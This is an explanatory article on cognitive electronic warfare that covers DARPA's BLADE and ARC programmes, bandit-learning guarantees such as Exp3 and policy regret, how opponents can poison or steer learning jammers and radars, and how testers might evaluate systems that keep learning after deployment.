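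Feedback is much better when a system protects its own equipment. Defence Industries' *Pentagon Looks To Adaptive EW Systems To Thwart Future Adversaries* describes an algorithm that chooses anti-jamming techniques based on past experience and can then detect whether the aircraft's own systems are working properly. If a radio receives its messages intact, for example, that is direct evidence that the technique worked.

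An invented example shows what is lost without such evidence. Suppose a response works half the time. When it works, the radar visibly stops tracking the aircraft in 80% of cases. When it fails, the radar still stops in 30% of cases, perhaps because the crew has switched it off to hide or another radar has taken over. If the system sees the tracking stop, the probability that its response worked is

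(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

If the tracking continues, the probability is 22%. With 73% as the result, the earlier learning rule raises the estimate from 50% to about 55%, whereas a confirmed success would have raised it to 60%.

The same uncertainty makes it harder to choose between responses. If response A works 70% of the time and response B 50%, the radar will visibly stop tracking 65% of the time after A and 55% after B, so the system sees a difference of 10 percentage points instead of 20. After ten attempts with each, a system that knew the true results would correctly prefer A about 82% of the time. A system that relied on the radar's visible behaviour would do so about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

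The difference in how often two responses produce a visible reaction equals the difference in how often they work, multiplied by (a − b), where a is the chance of a visible reaction when a response works and b is the chance when it fails. If a equals b, the system can't learn which response is better, however long it flies. If b is larger than a, it learns to prefer the worse response, so an opponent has a reason to fake reactions when a response fails.

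Early mistakes can also persist. If the system already estimates that a response works 90% of the time and the radar keeps tracking, the same calculation still gives a 72% probability that the response worked, because the earlier estimate outweighs the lack of a reaction. The estimate will fall, but slowly. Engineers could limit this by giving the system less confidence in its initial estimates, but it would then respond more to chance.

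Paul Tilghman, who managed ARC and its sister programme at DARPA, was less worried about errors. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he argues that electronic warfare is a good place to develop AI because the system does not control a lethal weapon and a bad decision can be corrected almost immediately. That is true of many errors, such as briefly jamming the wrong frequency. But the system must notice an error before correcting it, and a missile may be approaching the aircraft. In that case, Haigh's warning about rare modes is more persuasive.

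### Lookup, adaptive and cognitive systems on one scale

Haigh rates systems on two dimensions, understanding and decision-making. Understanding ranges from looking up data to combining several sources and inferring the intent behind an emitter's activity. Decision-making ranges from looking up a response to adapting it to the conditions and the mission. A system can be advanced in one and basic in the other, for example if it identifies radars with a deep network but takes every response from a fixed table.

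The table below simplifies this to what changes during the mission. Its adaptive example, HalcyonLink, is communications equipment made by L3Harris. Vedula and colleagues cite it as a system that keeps radio links working by cancelling interference.

| Type | What changes in flight | Response to an unlisted signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Nothing in the table or the rules | None, or a general default | F-35 mission data, which engineers rewrite between flights |
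| Adaptive | Settings or entries, under written rules | Whatever the rules provide for | HalcyonLink |
| Cognitive | The learned model itself | One that the system works out | The aim of ARC and its sister programme |

Sources disagree on whether ARC belongs in the last row. Vedula and colleagues list both DARPA programmes as adaptive systems, although they define cognitive systems by their ability to retrain or learn during use. But Steven Walker, then DARPA's acting director, described ARC to a Senate subcommittee as cognitive electronic warfare that learns "in real time what the adversary's radar is doing" (Walker (2017), in *Defense Innovation and Research*).

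Part of the disagreement may come from what people mean by learning. An adaptive system can learn a new radar's pulse interval by measuring it, without changing how it processes signals. Industry descriptions don't always clarify this distinction. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* quotes a description of a cognitive system as going "beyond writing its own software", which would be hard to test.

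### DARPA's test against radios

The sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), began in 2010 and dealt with wireless communications. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the goal was to replace slow laboratory work with a system that could detect and characterise new radio threats in the field, produce countermeasures and assess the damage. Lockheed Martin's contract eventually reached $29.4 million, including $13.4 million for a third phase that would end with tests over the air and on the move (AFCEA's *DARPA Awards BLADE Phase 3 Contract*).

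Those tests took place at a government site. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), a company press release, reports that engineers flew for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft. The learning software ran on Silencer, a Raytheon EW system. The test signals came from military radios, mobile phones and specialised datalinks. More than 25 people from several government organisations watched the system sense, characterise and jam adaptive communications.

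This is good evidence that the whole loop could run on an aircraft against real radio equipment, but weak evidence of how well it worked, because the release gives no number of attempts, success rate or comparison with an ordinary jammer. The test signals were instrumented, so the testers could presumably have compared the system's own estimate of the damage with what happened to the radios. That would have measured the quality of the feedback, but the release only calls the assessment "accurate".

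Lockheed Martin also credited BLADE with countering threats in "minutes, not months". That would be much faster than a laboratory process and could be fast enough against a radio network that operates all day, but it would often be too slow against a radar that is guiding a missile.

Walker told the subcommittee that by May 2017 the US Army was drawing on BLADE to develop requirements for its next-generation EW equipment. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

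### DARPA's test against radars

ARC addressed the harder problem of countering radars that were new, unknown or themselves adaptive. Its systems had to pick out an unknown radar among other signals, deduce the threat it posed, produce a countermeasure and assess its effect. DARPA wanted software that could go into existing EW systems without extensive changes to their radio hardware.

In the second phase, BAE Systems, one of the contractors, completed a closed-loop demonstration against simulated threats that react to the jammer. The company reported that its system had characterised and countered advanced threats, and planned to test it next against the most advanced radars in the American inventory (BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016)). Those radars would provide real receivers and processing, although an opponent's radars might behave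 differently. The third phase brought the total value of BAE's contract to $35.5 million.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) reports that in fiscal year 2016, prototypes ran in real time on EW systems supplied by the military services and operated "effectively" against unanticipated or ambiguous radar signals in a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory. The document doesn't give a success rate or identify who chose the signals. Who chose them matters because the software's designers may have expected signals that were new to the software.

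It is unclear how far the flight tests got. In May 2017 Walker testified that testing was under way with the Navy on F/A-18 combat aircraft and with the F-35 programme office. The budget document from the same month lists open-air testing as planned for the following fiscal year, and describes the current year's work as finding ranges, setting flight objectives and making the algorithms robust to realistic conditions. Some of the testing Walker described may therefore have been laboratory work on the aircraft's equipment.

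The open-air tests were still planned in February 2018, when DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) appeared. ARC's funding fell from $19.5 million in 2017 to $4.2 million in 2018 and then to zero. DARPA said this was because the programme was complete and had transitioned to the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. A transition means that the services received the technology, but they could have fielded it, used parts of it in another project or put it aside.

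Other evidence suggests that some of the work was still far from ready. In March 2021, according to Vedula and colleagues, the Air Force asked industry for cognitive EW technology for the F-15 that was at least as mature as a breadboard, an early working version in a laboratory. If ARC had produced something ready to install, the Air Force could have set a much higher minimum. But the F-15 may have needed something different, and the request is weak evidence about the Navy's progress.

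### What has reached service

Vedula and colleagues put cognitive EW in the middle of a nine-level scale of machine-learning maturity, because by 2021 nobody had fielded the algorithms and trained them on significant amounts of real-world data. They recommended starting with stored recordings and signals-collection aircraft, such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint, before moving to fighters. Analysts could later check many of the system's answers, which would supply some of the labels that are missing during a mission.

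The clearest public example of such a system moving towards service is the US Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures programme (REAM), for the EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft. Northrop Grumman received a contract worth more than $7.2 million in April 2018 to develop the programme's machine-learning algorithms (Laporta, 2018, *Northrop Grumman wins contract for REAM program*). Aviation Today gave a target of around 2025 for delivering it to the fleet.

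Janes describes the capability as part of the Growler Block II upgrade, which it lists as in development. The upgrade should make the aircraft better at processing and responding to unknown signals autonomously. The aircraft might learn in flight, or it might use a model that engineers train on the ground and that stays unchanged during the mission. A fixed model might handle unfamiliar signals very well, and it would be much easier to test than one that learns in flight.

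Testers could distinguish learning during the mission from learning before take-off by flying the system repeatedly against the same unfamiliar radar, with its updates switched on for half the flights and off for the rest. If it improved only with the updates on, it would be learning during the mission, but if the results were the same either way, the useful learning would have happened before take-off. None of the public accounts of BLADE, ARC or REAM described here includes this comparison, so they are better evidence that machine learning can help against unfamiliar signals than that learning in flight adds anything.

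The more recent sources still describe cognitive EW largely as a prospect. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* describes what such systems "are expected to" do, even after at least 15 years of research. In June 2026 Haigh still presented the fully cognitive system as a vision and advised developers to take small steps towards it. Secret systems may be further along, and some of ARC's software may already be flying. But these public accounts contain no evidence that a system in service has changed its own model during combat and performed better as a result.

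## What a learner can be guaranteed, and how an opponent can steer it

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has seen yet, which makes proofs attractive for a system that will learn from an opponent's future signals. Many existing proofs concern a simplified problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and sees only how well its own choice worked.

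Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between using the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and trying the others in case one is better (exploration). An early application to electronic warfare, *Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014), let a jammer choose its signal type, power and pulsing pattern this way. The paper proved that the jammer would settle on the best combination against a radio link that did not change.

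Older theory assumed that each option's rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) dropped that assumption. In this adversarial bandit problem, an opponent can set the reward of every option in every round to any number from 0 to 1. The opponent must choose all these numbers before the first round, so it can't react to the learner's choices.

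### Exp3 and its guarantee

The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what a chosen comparison strategy would have earned. Here the comparison strategy is to play the best single option in every round.

Auer and colleagues gave a learning algorithm called Exp3, which works as follows:

1. Give each of the K options a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose option i with probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ/(sum of all weights) + γ/K.
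3. Observe the reward x and divide it by pᵢ.
4. Multiply the chosen option's weight by exp(γ(x/pᵢ)/K), and leave the other weights alone.

The number γ sets how often the learner explores at random. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the learner trying some options less often than others. An option that the learner chooses one time in ten gets ten times the credit when it succeeds, so its average credit per round equals its true reward.

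With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.037. If the first choice succeeds fully, its weight rises by 3.7% and its probability goes from 10% to about 10.3%. One lucky result therefore changes much less than under the simple learning rule in the previous section.

For T rounds, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

2√(e − 1) × √(TK ln K)

whatever rewards the opponent wrote down. With K = 10, this gives:

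| Rounds | Bound on total regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 126 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1,258 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,580 | 0.013 |

A learner can't lose more than 100 in 100 rounds, so a bound of 126 guarantees nothing. The bound becomes informative only after about 160 rounds, and it falls to 0.1 per round after about 15,800. A jammer that needs two seconds to try something and judge the result would take almost nine hours to complete that many rounds. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second and makes a new choice with each one would take 16 seconds, so the theorem's usefulness might depend on the equipment.

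Exp3 could do much better than its bound in a short engagement, since the bound describes the worst case. But no algorithm can have a far better guarantee for every case, because Auer and colleagues also proved that for any learner there are rewards that cause regret of the order of √(KT). Guaranteeing faster learning requires knowing something about the problem in advance, such as the physics of the signal or the habits of the opponent.

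A learner can also have low regret and still fail in most rounds. If the best of ten jamming techniques works in only 2,000 of 10,000 rounds, a learner with regret of 1,258 succeeds in 742 rounds, which satisfies the theorem but is probably too few to protect an aircrew.

### Why ordinary regret misleads

The guarantee assumes that the opponent doesn't react, which fails in electronic warfare. Suppose a jammer has two techniques, A and B, which work 70% and 60% of the time against a radar's normal mode. The radar also has a backup mode that neither technique affects. Whenever the radar's crew encounters technique A, it uses the backup mode on the next pass.

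A jammer that always uses A will succeed 0.7 times on average in 100 passes, all on the first pass. Its ordinary regret is nevertheless zero, because we calculate regret by replaying the same 100 radar modes, and against those B would have succeeded 0.6 times on average, less than A's 0.7. But a jammer that always used B would never have triggered the backup mode, and would have succeeded about 60 times.

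*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) identifies a flaw in how ordinary regret compares the learner's choices with the alternatives. The comparison assumes that if the learner had chosen differently, the opponent would still have reacted to the learner's original choices. An algorithm can even keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into making every option fail. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

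Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the comparison strategy too. If rₜ is the reward in round t, given everything the learner has done so far, the two measures are

ordinary regret = max over y of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = max over y of Σ rₜ(y, …, y) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

with averages taken over the learner's random choices. In the example, the policy regret of always using A is about 59.

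Policy regret is the better measure, but it is much harder to calculate from a test. Testers can calculate ordinary regret from a record of what the opponent did, but for policy regret they need to know what the opponent would have done if the learner had acted differently. They therefore have to run the engagement again with a reactive simulator, and the simulator's accuracy limits the accuracy of the result.

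### One early move

Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Every learner has some option that it picks first with a probability p above zero. An opponent could make the learner lose every later round if it starts with that option, and win every later round otherwise. If the learner picks its first move at random from ten options, p is 0.1, and over 10,000 rounds it will lose about 1,000 on average. In any single run, it loses either no rounds or almost all of them. Its ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because after the first round all the options do equally well.

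*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the same construction to longer games in which the situation changes from step to step. The learner's only remedy in these games is to "go back in time and select a different policy".

The theorem's opponent is artificial, since no real opponent would punish a learner forever for an arbitrary first move. But revealing a secret technique has a similar effect, because nothing a jammer learns afterwards can undo the disclosure. Britain debated for more than a year before using Window, the foil strips it dropped to confuse radar, and a learner that explores at random would leave that decision to chance. The obvious precaution is for people to decide which techniques the learner can try.

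An opponent can also target a particular algorithm. Exp3's past choices and rewards fully determine its current probability of choosing each option, so an opponent who knows the program and sees each choice can calculate these probabilities. If the opponent then makes each option fail in proportion to its current probability, Exp3 drifts towards choosing all the options equally often, and with ten options it loses about a tenth of the available reward forever. Sticking to any single option would have cut the loss per round to almost nothing. An opponent who captured a jammer and extracted its software might be able to mount a similar attack.

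### Opponents with short memories

A guarantee is possible if the opponent's reaction depends only on the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues make the learner hold each option for a block of τ rounds, then update once using the average result. The first m rounds of a block are misleading, because the opponent is still reacting to the previous option. After that, the learner sees how the opponent behaves when it uses the new option consistently. The policy regret is at most

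τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where R is the original algorithm's ordinary regret. Longer blocks waste a smaller share of rounds but leave fewer updates to learn from. For Exp3 the best compromise makes policy regret grow as T to the power ⅔, instead of the square root of T.

With ten options, 10,000 rounds and an opponent who remembers only one round, the recommended block is four rounds and the bound is about 0.5 per round. Against an unreactive opponent, Exp3 guarantees 0.13 per round in those 10,000 rounds. Lowering the first bound to 0.13 would take about 650,000 rounds, or 65 times as many.

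Later work showed that most of this loss is unavoidable. An opponent with a one-round memory can impose a fixed penalty every time the learner switches options. For that problem, *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) gives a rate of T to the power ⅔, apart from logarithmic factors, and Gan (2026) settled the remaining factor in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*. Gan's learner improves slightly on simple blocks by switching at random moments within a block and giving extra weight to what it observes just before and after a switch. The improvement grows only slowly with T, so it would help little in a short engagement.

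Learners can do better if the opponent is more predictable. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gets regret back to the square root of T by assuming that the opponent follows a fixed rule with limited memory. It also assumes that a small change in the learner's policy produces only a small change in the opponent's response. The learner holds one policy for a whole stretch of play and ends the stretch early if a statistical test rejects its model of the opponent. Arora also proves that the algorithm needs this test.

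Smoothness is a strong assumption for a radar crew. A crew might ignore a technique until it became common enough to be a nuisance, then abandon the affected frequency. An automatic radar may react only to the last few pulses, but the organisation behind it keeps recordings for years. So the limited-memory results probably apply within a single pass, but a campaign is closer to the case where no guarantee is possible.

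### Radars that learn against jammers

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, simulated a radar that picks one of three frequencies for each of the four parts of a pulse, giving 81 combinations. A jammer tries to match the radar's frequencies. They counted the pulses each learner needed to keep its echo at least 3 decibels above the jamming and noise combined, or about twice as strong.

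| Learner | Jammer with a fixed mix of frequencies | Jammer that copies parts of the last two pulses | Jammer that targets the radar's most-used frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 9,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Deep Q-network | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Action modelling | 1,500 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Opponent modelling | 8 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

At the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second, Exp3 needed nine seconds against the fixed jammer, and the deep Q-network, a common kind of reinforcement learning, needed up to 20 minutes. The two new methods learn faster because they use more information. With action modelling, the radar observes which frequencies the jammer chose and calculates what each of the 81 combinations would have earned. With opponent modelling, it also predicts the jammer's next choice from recent history.

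Exp3's results show the problem with ordinary regret. Against the jammer that copied recent pulses, Exp3's average regret kept falling, as the theory requires. It still never reached a usable signal, because it was approaching the best fixed strategy and no fixed strategy was good enough.

Opponent modelling also has a mathematical guarantee, but with these numbers it is almost meaningless. The bound grows with the number of possible histories, and two pulses by each side allow at least 43 million. The bound would be vacuous until the radar had transmitted for almost nine days. The simulated radar learned in about two seconds because the jammer used only a small fraction of those possibilities.

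The good results also depend on the jammer never changing its rule. The method counts every past observation equally, so if it had seen the old rule 1,000 times in some situation, it would need about 1,000 observations of a new rule before the new one outweighed the old in its estimate. An opponent could follow a simple pattern until the radar relied on it, then switch. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) cites the criticism that most studies still use overly simple jammers, in games that last a single round or never change.

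Cautious learners can perform worse when there is no adversary. *Constrained Online Learning to Mitigate Distortion Effects in Pulse-Agile Cognitive Radar* (2020) tested Exp3-type learners in simulation. In ordinary interference, they converged more slowly than the other algorithms, so the radar detected targets less well. But when a jammer moved into whatever band the radar had just used, they beat Thompson sampling, a popular method that assumes each option's rewards follow a fixed pattern. The choice of algorithm should therefore depend on whether designers expect ordinary interference or a jammer, although a real radar will usually face both.

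### Faking failure is cheaper than faking success

An opponent who reacts to the system is already hard to learn against, and one who knows that the system is learning can also try to control what it learns. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) generates signals that fool an already trained recogniser, but an opponent has to transmit such a signal each time they want to fool it. If the opponent instead teaches the system something false, the effect can persist after they stop transmitting.

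*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each of the learner's choices and its reward, and can alter the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to make the learner prefer a particular inferior option, but doesn't know the true average rewards and has to estimate them during the attack.

An attacker can steer the learner toward an inferior option by making the better options look bad. Once the learner's estimates of those options are low, it rarely tries them again, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. The total amount by which the attacker alters rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The more obvious method, making the inferior option look good, requires far more tampering because the attacker has to alter the reward every time the learner chooses that option.

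In the first simulation, the learner picked the option with the best record but occasionally explored, less often over time. It chose the inferior option in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 with the attack. The attacker therefore altered at most six rewards. The second simulation used UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. Over ten million rounds, UCB chose the inferior option 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack.

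Part of that second result comes from allowing alterations of any size, so one enormous false loss could ruin an option's average. Real feedback usually has limits, so Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, kept all rewards between 0 and 1 and let the attacker replace the reward of every option except its target with zero. This still works against any learner with the best possible regret in a fixed environment, and the total alteration needed again grows with the logarithm of T. They also proved that an attacker can't steer UCB with less, because UCB keeps retrying every option whatever it observes, at least 15 times each in ten million rounds.

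An attacker needs fewer alterations to promote an option that works more often. By Rangi and colleagues' formula, promoting an option that really works 10% of the time could take 25 times as many alterations as promoting one that works 50% of the time. An opponent who wants to steer a jammer should therefore let a mediocre technique succeed quite often and pretend that the good ones have failed.

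An attacker can also steer Exp3, using the algorithm's own guarantee. Suppose one of ten options earns 0.5 in every round and an attacker sets the observed reward of all the others to zero. The theorem still applies to these false rewards, so Exp3's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 1,258. Each round spent on another option adds 0.5 to the regret, so Exp3 can spend at most about 2,500 rounds, or 25%, on them. Over a million rounds, that limit falls to 2.5%. Exp3 therefore reliably learns to prefer the option whose rewards the attacker leaves unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) studies this kind of attack. Earlier research had mostly studied it on learners that assume fixed reward patterns.

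In electronic warfare, the feedback consists of the opponent's own behaviour, so the opponent can manipulate it without intercepting anything. A radar crew that has lost track of an aircraft because of jamming could keep its beam pointed at the predicted position, as if it were still tracking. It could also make the jamming appear to have worked by shutting down while another radar takes over. Both tricks are risky, because a radar that keeps transmitting is easier to attack, and one that shuts down gives up a chance to shoot unless another can replace it. The mathematical results leave out such risks and measure only how much the attacker alters rewards. That amount grows logarithmically, which probably makes the attack look easier than it would be in combat.

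However, the proofs assume the learner has thousands of rounds to recover. If it has only 30 attempts, an opponent could determine the outcome of the whole engagement by faking a few failures at the start.

Attackers can also secretly change which option gets carried out instead of changing the reward, as in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020). This is harder because the attacker can't set the reward directly. On an aircraft, it would also normally require access to the equipment.

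### False examples

An opponent can steer a system that learns to classify signals by influencing what it receives, as well as how its actions turn out. Spam filters, for example, learn from mail that attackers send. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 1,000 of 10,000 legitimate messages and in 10 of 10,000 spam messages. Assuming both kinds of mail are equally common, a message containing the word is 99% likely to be legitimate, based on that word alone. An attacker then sends 1,000 spam messages that contain the word, and users correctly mark them as spam. The figure falls to 52%, so the filter has lost a useful clue and is more likely to block real invoices. The attacker achieved this by changing which examples the filter saw, even though every label was correct.

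A similar trick could work on adaptive systems that revise their library entries in flight. An opponent could change the signal of a harmless radar in the library in small steps, each close enough for the system to accept as a match, until the entry covers a mode the opponent plans to use to guide missiles.

The number of signals this attack needs depends on how the system updates. Let d be the largest difference between a signal and the entry that the system will accept, and suppose the opponent wants to move the entry by 5d. If each accepted signal moves the entry a fifth of the way towards itself, 25 signals are enough. If the entry is a plain average that began with ten genuine examples, each new signal counts for less than the one before, and the same shift takes about 1,550. The plain average would be just as slow to follow a radar whose transmitter really drifted with age.

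Radars can also use this kind of deception against an opponent's learning. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), an opponent watches a radar's choices to infer what it is optimising and plan countermeasures. The radar deliberately makes slightly worse choices to hide its objective. Small deviations were enough to confuse the opponent's inference considerably, but a radar that does this always loses some performance, even when no opponent is watching.

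### Making the learner forget

A system that faces changing opponents has to give old evidence less weight, and an opponent can also exploit that. In the simple learning rule from the previous section, each new result multiplies the weight of all earlier results by (1 − α). The example in the table is a technique that works 90% of the time, as the system correctly estimates.

| α | Consecutive failures before the estimate drops below 50% | Estimate after ten faked failures |
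|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 54% |
| 0.02 | 30 | 74% |

The fast learner detects an opponent's real counter within three attempts, but it will also abandon a good technique after three faked failures. The slow learner resists that trick but wastes 30 attempts when the counter is real, which could be an entire pass.

No setting of α avoids this trade-off, because a real change and a faked one give the learner the same data. If n results are enough to make a system adapt to a real change, an opponent who can fake n results of the same quality can make it adapt to a false one. More sophisticated learning rules have the same limit unless they use other information to tell the two cases apart.

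Forgetting can also happen because of storage. If a system keeps its last 1,000 signal groups and an opponent floods it with 1,000 new ones, the examples of a dangerous radar may be gone when that radar switches on. Engineers can reserve part of the memory for examples that nothing in flight may overwrite. That protects the radars they knew about before take-off, at the expense of space for new ones. (AI agents that keep notes between tasks have a related weakness.)

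### What the defences cost

The simplest protection is to limit how much one result can change the learner. Exp3 already has such a limit, since a single reward can multiply an option's weight by at most e, or about 2.7. Such limits stop attacks that rely on one or two enormous false losses. They do little against an opponent who can repeat small false losses, and they slow learning from accurate results by the same amount.

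Robust estimation replaces the average with an estimate that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median. If 3 of 15 measurements of a radar's pulse interval are wildly false, the average can end up anywhere, but the median stays within the range of the genuine measurements. With ordinary random noise and no attacker, the median needs about 57% more measurements than the average to be equally precise.

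The method doesn't work directly on results that are only success or failure, because a faked failure looks the same as a real one. If an opponent can falsify 10% of the results for each technique, a technique that works 70% of the time can look identical to one that works 50% of the time, however many results the system collects. Engineers can instead calculate a success rate for each encounter and take the median of those rates. To tolerate three fully faked encounters, the system needs at least seven encounters in total. Aircraft could pool their encounters to reach that number sooner, but then a trick that works on most of the aircraft would spread to the rest.

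If an attacker can alter rewards by a total of C, any such method has worst-case regret at least proportional to C. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* describes an earlier multi-layer defence that also works only against attacks up to a certain size.

Detection also makes the attacker's job harder. If an option's rewards are supposed to be stable, a sudden drop near the start is suspicious. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an attack designed to evade one detection method succeeds only under certain conditions, including one on the reward from the first option the learner tries. This is encouraging for stable environments, but in electronic warfare a sudden drop might also mean that the opponent has found a counter, which is what the system most needs to learn quickly.

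Trusted data is the only one of these defences that adds information. Rangi and colleagues let the learner check the true reward in rounds it chooses. To restore the best possible regret, however much the attacker alters, the learner needs only a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of T, but fewer are not enough. It can either concentrate its checks in the early rounds and then commit to an option, or keep checking whichever options it has tried least.

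The result needs two conditions that are hard to meet in combat. First, the learner must be able to make as many checks as it turns out to need. With a fixed budget of B checks, Rangi and colleagues can only limit regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, and only against an attacker who must commit before seeing the learner's choice. Ignoring constants, 100 checks in 10,000 rounds would limit regret to about 1,000, and halving that limit would take 400 checks. Second, the true rewards must follow a fixed pattern. If the opponent changes a radar, the earlier checks no longer apply to it, and the learner has to make new ones.

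A jammer also has few ways to verify its results. Another aircraft might see a missile miss, or a drone might watch the launcher, but much of the reliable evidence comes from analysts who compare recordings after landing. A system that waited for the analysts before changing its estimates would be hard to fool, but it wouldn't learn during the mission. A compromise is to let unverified results make small, temporary changes in flight and let only verified ones change what the system carries into the next mission. An opponent could still mislead the system during one mission, but would have to fool the analysts as well to mislead it for longer.

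## Testing the learning process and approving change in advance

Testers can examine a learning system's update procedure, U, but not the states it will reach after deployment. Haigh therefore argues that they should validate the learning process rather than the learned model.

In ordinary machine learning, engineers train a model on one part of their data and test it on the other. If the score is good enough, they release the model, and the score describes the released version. A cognitive system continues training after release because observations made in service go back into the model. A test of the learning process has to include these updates. Testers present something new, let the system update itself, and measure what it gained and lost.

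An abstract for one of Haigh's talks, GovEvents' *Assuring Cognitive EW Systems*, says that such a system "may never be the same twice" and that testing must become continuous instead of a "final exam". Haigh wants testers to evaluate learning goals alongside other performance measures, and notes that most existing tools focus on development and give too little attention to what happens after deployment.

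### Turning learning goals into measurements

Haigh lists 12 learning goals, ranging from accuracy to portability between computers, but gives no formulas or pass marks. The table uses invented pass marks to show how testers could measure some of the goals that matter most when facing an opponent.

| Goal | Measurement | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Encounters with a new radar before the system identifies it 80% of the time | Ten or fewer, in 95% of copies |
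| Examples needed | The same count after engineers remove half the pre-mission data | 15 or fewer |
| Stability | Largest fall in accuracy on any known radar | 2 percentage points |
| Performance on held-out emitters | Share of signals from unseen radar families that the system flags as unfamiliar | 90% |
| Calibrated confidence | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 5 percentage points |

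The requirement in the table covers 95% of copies because an average learning rate may not reveal copies that never learn. If nine copies out of ten need four encounters and the tenth never succeeds, the median is still four.

Removing training data to see the effect is called an ablation test. The Association of Old Crows (2026), a professional society for electronic warfare, lists it in a June 2026 course agenda as a way of finding how much data a system needs beforehand. This is useful to know because good recordings of foreign radars are scarce. If a system learns just as well from half of them, testers can keep the other half for testing.

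Averages are also a misleading measure of stability. A receiver with 500 radars in its library could completely lose the ability to recognise one of them, and its average accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

When testers hold out emitters, they should remove whole families of radars from the training data, since two models from the same manufacturer may be nearly identical. They should also record how the system classifies the signals it fails to flag, because mistaking an unknown missile radar for a different missile radar is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a weather radar.

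A system has calibrated confidence if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Testers can sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. For example, a receiver might give 600 answers with 95% confidence and get 540 right, then give 400 answers with 70% confidence and get 280 right. It is overconfident by 5 points in the larger group and accurate in the smaller one, so its calibration error is 3 points.

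Learning can make calibration worse, because a receiver in flight trains partly on labels it assigned itself. If it labels a series of ambiguous signals as the same radar, its confidence in that label will rise even if the label is wrong. Testers therefore need to measure calibration both before and after learning.

Each copy should have to meet all the requirements in the same run. Otherwise a developer could pass the stability test with a system that barely learns, and the learning-rate test with one that overwrites what it learned earlier.

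### An experiment with many copies

To find out where learning might lead, testers can start many identical copies of a system and give each one a different history. A trial could run like this:

1. Before the first run, testers save the starting state and write down what will count as a failure.
2. They draw a random sequence of 40 encounters for each copy, varying the radars, the terrain and how the opponent behaves. Some opponents ignore the system, some react to it, and some fake their reactions to mislead it.
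3. Each copy goes through its own sequence and keeps its memory from one encounter to the next.
4. After every ten encounters, testers duplicate the copy, switch off learning in the duplicate, and test the duplicate on a standard set of known and held-out radars. They then delete the duplicate so that the copy itself learns nothing from the test.
5. A second copy with its updates switched off meets the same opponents, which shows how much the learning helped.

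The Association of Old Crows' course was also due to cover a fielded system, with results showing that learning during the mission outperformed an adaptive approach. If the results are as advertised, they would provide the comparison that public accounts of DARPA's programmes lack.

Testers need to score the whole path because a copy can go wrong and then recover. In this invented example, the scores are the percentages of known missile radars that each of three copies identifies correctly.

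| Copy | Start | After 10 encounters | After 20 | After 30 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| B | 96 | 95 | 61 | 88 | 97 |
| C | 96 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

All three copies finish with the same score, but an aircraft carrying copy B would have missed more than a third of the missile radars around the middle of the mission. If the testers had defined failure as any score below 90, copy B would have failed. Testers could still miss a brief dip between two tests, so they should also log every decision.

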